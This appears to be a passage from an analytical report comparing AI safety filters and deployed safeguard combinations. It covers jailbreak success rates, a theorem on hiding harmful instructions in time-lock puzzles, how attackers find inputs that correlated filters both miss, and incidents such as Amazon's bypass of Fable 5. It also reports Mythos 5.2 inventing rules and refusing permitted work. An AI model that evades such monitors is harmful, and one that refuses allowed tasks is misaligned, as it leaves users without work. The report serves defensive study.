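| Jailbroken, 5% loss | 36% | 99% |
| Jailbroken, score falls from 74% to 32% | 0.01% | 10% |

With a 5% loss and a few retries, an attacker does almost as well as with an unprotected model. Benchmark scores may not predict success in a laboratory. Still, an argument that relies on a large loss would need evidence about the least damaging jailbreak, because an average over many jailbreaks includes clumsy ones that an attacker would avoid.

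OpenAI argues that performance degrades and costs rise steeply if a cyberattacker needs a separate jailbreak for each of dozens to hundreds of turns. This argument is little reassurance against a universal jailbreak that keeps working throughout the operation. Penligent reports that the universal jailbreaks found in GPT-5.6 supported long agentic tasks and appeared to preserve the model's performance.

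The remaining protection is delay. A developer who relies on it should show that monitoring detects the attacker's search for a bypass and leads to a response before the attacker succeeds.

### A theorem about filters weaker than the model

An operator usually wants a filter that costs much less to run than the model it guards. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this difference can make some harmful prompts undetectable. Their main theorem makes three assumptions:

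- The filter reads only the prompt and runs much faster than the model. Its developer can send the model test prompts during training, but the filter cannot read the model's internals in use.
- The filter must accept almost all innocent prompts, and there are many different ones.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve.

A well-known candidate for such a puzzle asks for

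s = x^(2^t) mod N

where N is the product of two large secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. Anyone else, as far as mathematicians know, has to square x and take the remainder t times in a row, and extra computers do not help because each step needs the result of the one before.

In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle. The attacker then takes a program that writes innocent prompts by using random numbers to choose words, and replaces those numbers with the puzzle. The resulting text looks like any other innocent prompt. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the puzzle from the text, spends time t solving it and follows the instruction. A filter that cannot spend that long cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one, so it must either let the attack through or block innocent prompts as well.

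Ball and colleagues prove only that such a model exists, not that every model has this weakness. Ordinary chatbots are not known to decode puzzles from the word choices in a prompt. The result is most relevant to models that someone has deliberately tampered with. They also prove versions that defeat more powerful prompt filters, but these require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key built for the purpose.

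They concede that the constructed models are contrived, but point out that a seemingly contrived flaw in Ethereum smart contracts led to the theft of more than $60 million in 2016, and that some language models behave differently in training and deployment. These examples are a reason to take theoretical weaknesses seriously, but they are not evidence that real models have this one.

The main theorem need not apply to a filter that reads the answer. A hidden instruction may get past the prompt check, but if the model answers with a plain recipe for a weapon, an output classifier can still recognise it. Ball and colleagues prove a different result for outputs, in which even a filter with more computing power than the model cannot separate harmful answers from safe ones. This result applies only where harm is hard to judge from the text, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly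 recommends excluding certain clients.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot make it safe, but the theorems establish less than that for real systems. The narrower practical lesson is that a filter should have access to as much of the model's computation as possible. An activation probe has such access and is not covered by the main theorem, but this does not prove that probes work.

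The UK AI Security Institute describes a more ordinary version of the same problem. Upgrading the model but not the monitor can make the system easier to attack, because the new model may be able to interpret languages or encodings that the monitor cannot.

### How much a further layer adds

Suppose that two filters check every exchange and either can block it. A harmful exchange gets through only if both miss it. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, then

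P(both miss) = m₁ · m₂ + ρ · √( m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂) )

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 · 0.1 = 1% of attacks. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the square root √(0.1 · 0.9 · 0.1 · 0.9) equals 0.09, and both miss 0.01 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 5.5%, more than five times as much. The second filter then misses 55% of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 10% of attacks overall.

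Figures from OpenAI give an idea of real correlations. It tested the GPT-5.6 monitoring system on deliberately difficult examples and published the share that it caught from the prompt, from the response and overall. If all three figures cover the same examples, and "overall" means that at least one check caught the exchange, the formula gives these results:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
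| Prompt check misses | 12.3% | 25.1% |
| Response check misses | 10.3% | 20.2% |
| Both would miss if independent | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Both missed | 5.2% | 19.4% |
| Implied correlation | 0.39 | 0.82 |

In cybersecurity, adding the prompt check to the response check lowered the miss rate by less than one percentage point. Some correlation between the two checks is unsurprising, because they belong to the same monitoring system.

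OpenAI tries to reduce correlation between other layers by training the model's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers. The benefit is unknown because OpenAI does not report a joint miss rate for the two. Karne's experiment with softened wording suggests that the harmful requests that get past a model's refusals may also be the hardest for a text classifier to catch.

Small tests cannot settle whether a second classifier reliably catches what the first one misses. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), an automated attacker had 20 tries at getting each of 30 harmful prompts past a small classifier. It succeeded with one prompt, which a second, larger model flagged with full confidence. This is encouraging, but with a single case, the share of prompts that both models miss could be anywhere from zero to almost the first classifier's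 own miss rate. The researchers acknowledge this imprecision and that they did not test stronger adaptive attacks.

All these averages also assume that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker looks for inputs that both filters miss and so succeeds more often than either average suggests. Even someone who makes 20 independent random tries has an 18% chance of getting past two filters at least once if they jointly miss 1% of attacks, and a 68% chance if they jointly miss 5.5%. Someone who learns from each failure can do better. With independent filters that each miss 10%, a random search takes 100 tries on average. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked an attempt, and can work on one without losing progress against the other, it takes about 20 tries, 10 for each filter. Operators can make this harder by returning the same fallback response whichever filter blocks the attempt.

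More layers also block more harmless exchanges. Two filters that each wrongly block 0.05% of them will together block up to 0.1%. To keep the total at 0.05%, the operator has to raise at least one threshold, which lets more attacks past that filter. A fair test would therefore set the pair of filters and the single filter to the same total false-positive rate before comparing them.

### Training the model to suit its filter

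The model and its filter are also two layers, and training can make them fail together. Developers often train a model so that the filter blocks fewer of its answers. The model may then learn to write answers that score just below the threshold, where the filter makes the most mistakes.

In October 2025, Ball and Haupt proposed Boundary Guidance, which trains the model to avoid this region. (Sarah Ball is an author of both this paper and the impossibility theorem.) Let t be the filter's harm score and τ its threshold. Below τ, the user sees the answer, and its expected value falls as t rises because it is more likely to be harmful. Above τ, the filter blocks the answer, and the value of blocking rises with t. If the operator has chosen τ well, the two values are equal at τ, so the system does worst there. Ball and Haupt therefore reward distance from a threshold of 0.5:

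R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) − 0.5|

where u measures helpfulness. An answer that scores 0.45 gets a bonus of 0.05, while one that scores 0.05 gets 0.45. A clearly harmful answer that scores 0.95 also gets 0.45, because the filter can easily block it.

They trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then judged what the user would see, with a blocked answer counting as harmless but unhelpful. The share of jailbreak answers with a score below 0.1 or above 0.9 rose from 80–93% to 97–100%, so the training had its intended effect on the scores. The average results were:

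| Model | Harm before | Harm after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 |

The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B models were not statistically significant. Harm fell in every model, by nearly four fifths in these two. But these results compare each model with itself before training, so they do not show how much better Boundary Guidance is than simply penalising blocked answers.

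The method needs a capable model and a capable filter. When Ball and Haupt left out the helpfulness reward, the larger models still did well, but the smallest one refused almost everything, and its helpfulness score on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24. The 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10 with the smaller ShieldGemma 2B as the filter.

Another variant shows the danger of rewarding harmful answers that are easy to block. It encouraged clearly harmful answers to prompts that a classifier flagged as unsafe. The models refused less and wrote more explicit answers, some of which the filter missed. For the 14B model, harm rose from 0.14 to 0.27.

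Even the standard version is safe only while a suitable filter is running. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could push the model towards answers that the filter misclassifies with high confidence, and they have not tested what happens if an operator later replaces the filter. No one adapted attacks to the trained models either. There is therefore good evidence that Boundary Guidance reduces borderline mistakes on a fixed set of prompts, but no evidence that it makes a model more resistant to a persistent attacker.

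### The three families compared

No published study seems to have tested all three families against the same attackers at the same false-positive rate. Sharma and colleagues came closest on bypass resistance by replaying red-teaming prompts, but the attackers had written those prompts to defeat classifiers, and the test included no hard shield. Anand and colleagues compared a rule-based shield with a model-based judge, but only on whether agents followed procedures. The table shows what researchers have tested side by side for harmful or otherwise forbidden text.

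| Criterion | Policy reweighting | Hard shield | Harm classifier | Head-to-head test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Broad, but weaker on prompts unlike the training data | Only what a checkable rule describes | Harms in its usage rules and examples; uneven across languages | None |
| False positives | Hard to count, because useful answers disappear without a block | Depend on how broad the rule is | Adjustable through the threshold | None |
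| Delay | None after training; often large during generation | Almost none, unless a model has to interpret text | Small for probes, larger for models that write out reasoning | Reweighting during generation and a shield only (He and colleagues) |
| Computation per request | Almost none after training; one or more extra model passes per token during generation | Almost none | From almost none for a probe to a second model's pass over the text | Reweighting during generation and a shield only (He and colleagues) |
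| Bypass resistance | Harmful answers become rarer but remain possible | Exact for the rule as written; none against harm outside it | Tens of expert hours in the best-documented systems, far less in others | Refusal training with and without classifiers (Sharma and colleagues); no shield |
| Repair after a failure | Slow, because the main model needs retraining | Minutes, if a new rule can describe the failure | Faster than retraining the main model | None |

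## What deployed combinations show

No laboratory has published a controlled comparison of the three families, but several have deployed combinations of them, and some of those have failed in public. Anthropic has documented its system in the most detail, so most of the evidence about how a combination behaves in use, and how a company repairs it, concerns Claude, and much of it comes from Anthropic itself.

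### Anthropic's ASL-3 protections

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which become stricter as models become more capable. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's protections against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons meet the third level. This level applies to models that might significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, make or use such weapons.

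The standard requires robustness to "persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to identify the most likely routes to harm and put significant obstacles in their way. It did not set a numerical threshold, because nobody has real-world statistics on how much AI contributes to such weapons. It concedes that the standard could be read more strictly. Anthropic wrote the standard, chose the interpretation and judged that it had passed, so the report is best treated as a detailed argument by an interested party.

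The argument starts from a particular attacker, a non-expert who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The easiest way for this person to get them would be a universal jailbreak from the internet that leaves the model's abilities intact. Anthropic's measures against this are:

- Safety training and real-time Constitutional Classifiers.
- Offline monitoring, in which more powerful classifiers look for jailbreaks afterwards, when speed no longer matters.
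- Access controls, which let customers with a legitimate need work without the real-time classifiers once Anthropic has vetted them by hand.
- A bug bounty of $1,500 to $26,000 for each universal jailbreak.
- Outside firms that search forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.
- A plan for repairs, which can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. A new design would take weeks or months.

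Only the training and the classifiers can stop an exchange while it is happening. Most of the other measures reduce how long a bypass keeps working. Anthropic expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on 10–20% of days or fewer. If each repair takes five days, 10% means a new public jailbreak appears every 50 days.

If a jailbreak works on one day in five to ten, as forecast, a 60-day project would include six to 12 such days. Such limited access would be a serious obstacle for someone who needs help whenever an experiment goes wrong, but a small one for someone who can ask every question in an afternoon and work from the answers. Anthropic says it is unsure how likely the second case is, and it provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis.

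### Evidence for the ASL-3 classifiers

Before release, Anthropic measured how often the new classifiers blocked either a prompt or the model's response to it. These are its own figures:

| Test | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
| Questions from an internal trial on biological attacks | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions in 10,000 versions disguised by known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
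| Successful attacks from an earlier bug bounty | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are partly expected. Both benchmarks deliberately leave out the most dangerous questions, so a classifier with the intended scope should let some of the remaining questions through. The classifiers that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming blocked 93.1% of the attacks used in the last row, so the miss rate fell from 6.9% with those classifiers to 1.7% in that row.

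However, all five tests used fixed prompts. Anthropic's evidence about attackers who adapt came mainly from its public challenge of February 2025, in which four people got past all eight levels. It estimates that each needed at least 33 hours, with an average of 50. After getting answers to seven questions, they needed at least three more hours for the last one. But the challenge's classifiers were larger than the deployed ones and could block more harmless requests, and Anthropic warns that the deployed system might be weaker.

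Anthropic also argued that successful jailbreaks gave worse answers than an unprotected model. Its graders awarded points for correct details, and over the eight questions the jailbroken answers earned 69% as many points as the unprotected model's. On one question, though, the jailbroken answers scored higher, with 4.8 points compared with 4.4. Anthropic also notes that the attackers had no reason to improve an answer once it had passed. Its later finding that an automated attack reduced models' capability by less than 5% greatly weakens the argument.

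The evidence on repair is stronger. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming and divided them by date. It had language models write variations on the older attacks, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer attacks. The share of newer attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. As in practice, the classifier had to stop attacks that came after the ones used to train it. But the later attackers were not responding to the repaired classifier, and attackers who were would probably succeed more often.

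Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes, and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deployment could add days. The repair also raised the system's block rate on difficult but harmless biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reverse the increase.

### Eleven months without a filter

All these figures are for periods when the classifiers are running. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that if its output classifiers were down and the model answered harmful questions, it would consider any such period somewhat worse than one with a working universal jailbreak. It expected these periods to be rare and planned to test regularly whether the safeguards worked consistently across its products.

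Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité de ses IA*, reports a much longer gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its second risk report. The filters for biological weapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by the company's human contractors. The contractors are a far smaller group than the public, so the gap probably created much less risk than the same failure on Claude.ai would have. Still, anyone seeking a forbidden answer on those platforms had only the model's own refusals to overcome.

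The gap went unnoticed or unrepaired for longer than any public jailbreak Anthropic had considered in its forecast. Improving the classifier would not have helped. An operator could catch this kind of failure with little effort by regularly testing every route to the model, including internal tools, with a few prompts that the filter must block, and raising an alarm if any of them gets an answer.

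### Fable 5 before the suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic, the model's cyber safeguards consisted of safety training, classifiers with a wide safety margin, access controls and offline monitoring. In the month before the launch, the company moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

Anthropic used access controls to reserve Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners in its Project Glasswing, who did defensive security work with it. It later offered verification to biologists and security professionals too. Davis, in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, quotes the company's admission in October that a review could take days or weeks and that the programmes did not cover every plan or platform. Until their review is finished, these users can still have legitimate requests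 blocked because of the wide margin.

Anthropic kept customers' data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks that the classifiers had missed. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this had a real downside with customers. It also reports that, before launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. Several of these testers were independent, but Anthropic wrote the summary of their results.

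### From the Amazon report to the return

Amazon's researchers found a narrower bypass. According to Anthropic, they got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and produce one exploit demonstration, essentially by asking it to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws.

The report reached the US government, and on 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

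The government cited national security, but its case is publicly known mainly through Anthropic, which disputed it. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which Anthropic understood to be the government's concern.

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure resume using Mythos 5 (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*. The government apparently found it easier to approve a list of organisations than a filter, so the version with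 fewer safeguards came back first, but to far fewer users.

Anthropic's repair was a single new classifier tuned to the Amazon technique, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. If the rate were exactly 99% and attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. Sixty-eight blocked attempts would also give its monitoring many chances to detect the attack. However, the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

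The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before the department withdrew the controls. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new versions and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is encouraging about the system as a whole, but it does little to show that the repair mattered, because the praise also covers the version that the government had just taken off the market. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 but gave no test results.

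Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. As part of the truce, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and to let them test fixes independently. If the testers publish what they find, outsiders will depend less on the company's account next time.

### How dangerous the bypass was

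Anthropic's main defence was that weaker models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 were among the weaker models that found the vulnerabilities, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who saw the Amazon report, said the prompts "worked because they were defensive requests" (quoted by Willison, 16 June). Defenders need a model to find a bug, fix it, and write a test that confirms the fix. She argued that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software. The new classifier left the model unchanged, but it affected users much as she predicted, by flagging more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

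Anthropic's comparison also weakens the case for its own fix, the new classifier. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could both find the vulnerabilities and produce the demonstration in Anthropic's tests. A user who repeats the Amazon researchers' requests might therefore get the same outputs from Opus 4.8, unless it has safeguards that stop it.

The classifier would matter if the technique also worked on harder targets. Anthropic considers the model underlying Fable 5 better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Weaker models can find the flaws in one codebase, but that doesn't show what the same prompts would reveal in code where only this model can find anything. A convincing test would run the technique on software with serious flaws that the weaker models had already missed. If Fable 5 found them, the government would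 have had good reason to worry about the bypass despite its trivial first results, whereas if the classifiers stopped it, Anthropic would be right to call the bypass minor.

Anthropic also objected to the standard behind the order. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, developers would have to stop releasing frontier models altogether. This is hard to deny, since the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system in its 2025 report. But a recall decision then depends on how serious the particular jailbreak is, and in June 2026 the company and the government had no shared way to judge that.

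### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low or zero score | High score |
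|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output matches a domain expert's work or greatly speeds up an expert |
| Breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

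Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, and ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. If a jailbreak produces 50 candidate exploits and two of them work, it scores lower on capability gain because the attacker still needs hacking expertise to pick out those two.

The assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software or if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. The Amazon bypass presumably belongs at CJS-0, by Anthropic's account of it.

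Measuring what a jailbreak adds to existing tools makes sense when deciding about a single jailbreak, since blocking what anyone can get elsewhere protects nobody. But when one developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, equivalent jailbreaks of every other model count as less severe. Each company can then truthfully say that its own failure adds little, even as overall risk rises.

Adding the scores is also questionable, because a small gain from a public prompt that works everywhere may outscore an expert-level gain from a technique that is hard to find and use. The option to raise a level can correct this, but using it requires the kind of judgement that the scale was supposed to make more consistent. The Frontier Model Forum's draft has similar axes. Under either draft, someone still has to test what a jailbreak can do on hard targets.

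Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It also set up a team to watch for reports around the clock and invited researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks through HackerOne.

### An unconfirmed report about a repaired jailbreak

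iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item of 5 December, reports a security researcher's claim that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked as "resolved" still works on Claude, and that the company did not answer his messages.

The item links to *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (Kuszmar, 2026), an article the researcher himself published in IEEE Spectrum in July. The jailbreak is older than the article and has the same name as one in *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (CERT Coordination Center, 2025), an April 2025 security notice that covers Claude and many other systems. Both sources support the original discovery but predate the new test. The claim that the jailbreak still works is therefore unconfirmed, and only the researcher's own account supports it.

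### Reweighting in service

The hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers about building frontier language models was a form of reweighting. It covered requests about training pipelines, distributed computing systems and specialised chips. *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* (2026) lists the possible methods as altered prompts, steering vectors (which push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) and further tuning of its parameters.

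Anthropic estimates that the safeguard affected fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The company ended the practice on 10 June, after two days. Reweighting was technically well suited to the purpose, because an attacker who cannot tell that a filter has acted does not know to work around it, but the secrecy also misled honest researchers.

In November, Anthropic returned to reweighting by training, this time openly. It trained Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to hold back certain abilities that could directly speed up the creation of new AI systems. The training was not supposed to affect ordinary programming, hardware development or traditional machine-learning research.

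Users soon complained that Claude was leaving tasks unfinished, and some accused Anthropic of training it to sabotage their work. Anthropic denied this, but its own tests had found a reliability problem in Mythos 5.2. On open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, the model stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions. In repeated programming tests, it left feasible work unfinished in 6% to 13% of medium and hard sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1.

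Anthropic attributes the early stops to excessive caution. During long tasks, the model sometimes makes up rules for itself and follows them so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. The company says that models without the new training, including Opus 5.5, also behave this way, which suggests that the training is not the only cause, though it could have made the problem worse. To find out, Anthropic would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in this training, as OpenAI's researchers did for safe-completions. Changes to the instructions and to the software around the agent reduced early stops, so part of the problem can be fixed without retraining.

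The side effects of reweighting are hard to trace because it leaves no log entry. When a retrained model stops before finishing a task, the cause could be the safety training, another part of the training, or the difficulty of the task. Anthropic had to ask users to send in their session identifiers so it could investigate individual cases.

### OpenAI's monitors and restricted access

OpenAI's 2025 monitors had two tiers. A small, fast classifier looked for exchanges on a sensitive topic, and a reasoning model then judged those exchanges against more detailed rules. This cascade resembles Anthropic's, except that Anthropic's first-stage probe estimates whether an exchange is harmful, while OpenAI's classifier only had to recognise the topic.

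Recognising a subject is the easier task, so the first tier can catch most plainly worded requests. However, it can miss requests that disguise their subject. If a user replaces every biological term with a word from cookery, the topic filter may pass the exchange as a recipe without sending it to the reasoning model, which might have detected the code. A topic filter also sends a large share of a biologist's harmless questions to the second tier, which uses more computation but does not necessarily lead to a refusal.

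OpenAI's published miss rates for the GPT-5.6 monitors correspond to a recall of 94.8% in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. These are self-reported results on difficult examples that OpenAI selected, so recall on ordinary misuse is probably higher. The monitors missed almost four times as large a share of examples in cybersecurity as in biology, and this gap is more informative than either recall figure.

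The UK AI Security Institute kept finding universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its launch, which is independent evidence of the same weak point.

OpenAI relied more on restricting access with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra refused far more cyber jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests, but OpenAI still limited who could use its strongest cyber capabilities. Anthropic had made a similar decision when it separated Mythos 5 from Fable 5. Both companies had classifiers and safety training but would not rely on them alone for their most capable cyber models.

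Outsiders cannot verify most of OpenAI's figures. In October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports published with OpenAI's major models, resigned in protest. The blogger thezvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that companies building this technology "aren't being nearly careful enough". His criticism makes independent checks of the published recall figures more valuable, although it was about safety culture in general and is not evidence that those figures are wrong.

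### Google, Meta and cloud products

Google's detailed figures on activation probes come from experimental versions, not the probes deployed in Gemini. These figures do not show which thresholds Google uses, which other filters run alongside the probes, or how many real requests the system blocks.

The best outside evidence about Google's combination is FAR.AI's estimate that finding a universal jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro costs less than $300. This suggests weak protection overall, but it cannot show which layer failed.

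Llama Guard is Meta's best-documented filter, and other developers install it alongside their own models. Its benchmark scores are public, and competitors have tested it too. Those scores are weak evidence of how well a particular product is filtered, because the developer who installs Llama Guard decides what it checks and what happens when it flags something.

Cloud companies sell guardrails as a service, and the customer typically chooses the forbidden topics, adds lists of banned words and sets the thresholds. IBM's classifiers are separate, so a bank and a school, for example, can switch on different ones. The vendor's detection rates apply at most to the settings it tested. A customer who loosens a threshold after complaints no longer knows how much the filter catches and needs to test it again.

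Public information is also limited when one company's model runs on another company's cloud. Anthropic's standard requires it to document how it protects models in such environments. Anthropic says it has done so internally, but it keeps the details confidential.

| Provider | Documented layers | Public evidence | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Safety training, classifiers, vetted access, offline monitoring | Block rates, red-teaming results, accounts of failures | Mostly Anthropic; some outside testers |
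| OpenAI | Safety training, two-tier monitors, restricted access | Refusal and recall rates, jailbreaks found before launch | OpenAI; UK AI Security Institute |
| Google | Activation probes | Miss rates in experiments, cost of a jailbreak | Google DeepMind; FAR.AI |
| Meta | Llama Guard, for others to install | Benchmark scores | Meta; competing developers |
| Cloud guardrails | Classifiers and rules that customers configure | Descriptions of the design, some test results | Mostly vendors |

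### How companies repaired the failures

The failures had different causes and needed different repairs. The table leaves out the missing filters on the contractors' platforms, which only need to be switched on.

| Failure | Repair | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| New attacks on the ASL-3 classifiers, in Anthropic's test | Classifier retrained on variations of known attacks | Harmless biology questions blocked: 17.9% before, 21.5% after |
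| Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 | New classifier for the technique | More false positives in coding and debugging |
| Fable 5's blocks on harmless biology | Rules rewritten with exemptions, classifier retrained | No published comparison of missed harmful requests |
| Hidden weakening of Fable 5's answers | Visible blocks instead | Attackers can now see when the filter acts |
| Universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Mitigated before release | Testers expected to find similar ones |

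Both times that Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop more attacks, the classifier also blocked more harmless requests. A few such repairs can widen the safety margin considerably without anyone deciding to do so. An operator should therefore measure false positives after every repair, on the traffic most similar to the attack, and plan a second round of training to remove the false positives that the first one added. The second round for Fable 5's biology classifier came about two months after launch, while the new cyber classifier had taken less than three weeks.

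Technical work is only part of repairing a safety filter. According to Anthropic's 2025 figures, the company can train and evaluate a new classifier in under three hours, but Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks while Anthropic and the government examined the evidence, tested the safeguards and negotiated. An agreed severity scale or a way to verify users might have shortened the outage.

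Narrowing access works immediately and doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it is the natural emergency measure while a new classifier is being prepared. But an operator can only narrow access selectively if it knows who its users are. The order of 12 June covered foreign nationals, and Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it could not tell which users were foreign nationals. An operator that has verified its critical users in advance could keep hospitals, infrastructure companies and security teams connected and suspend everyone else.
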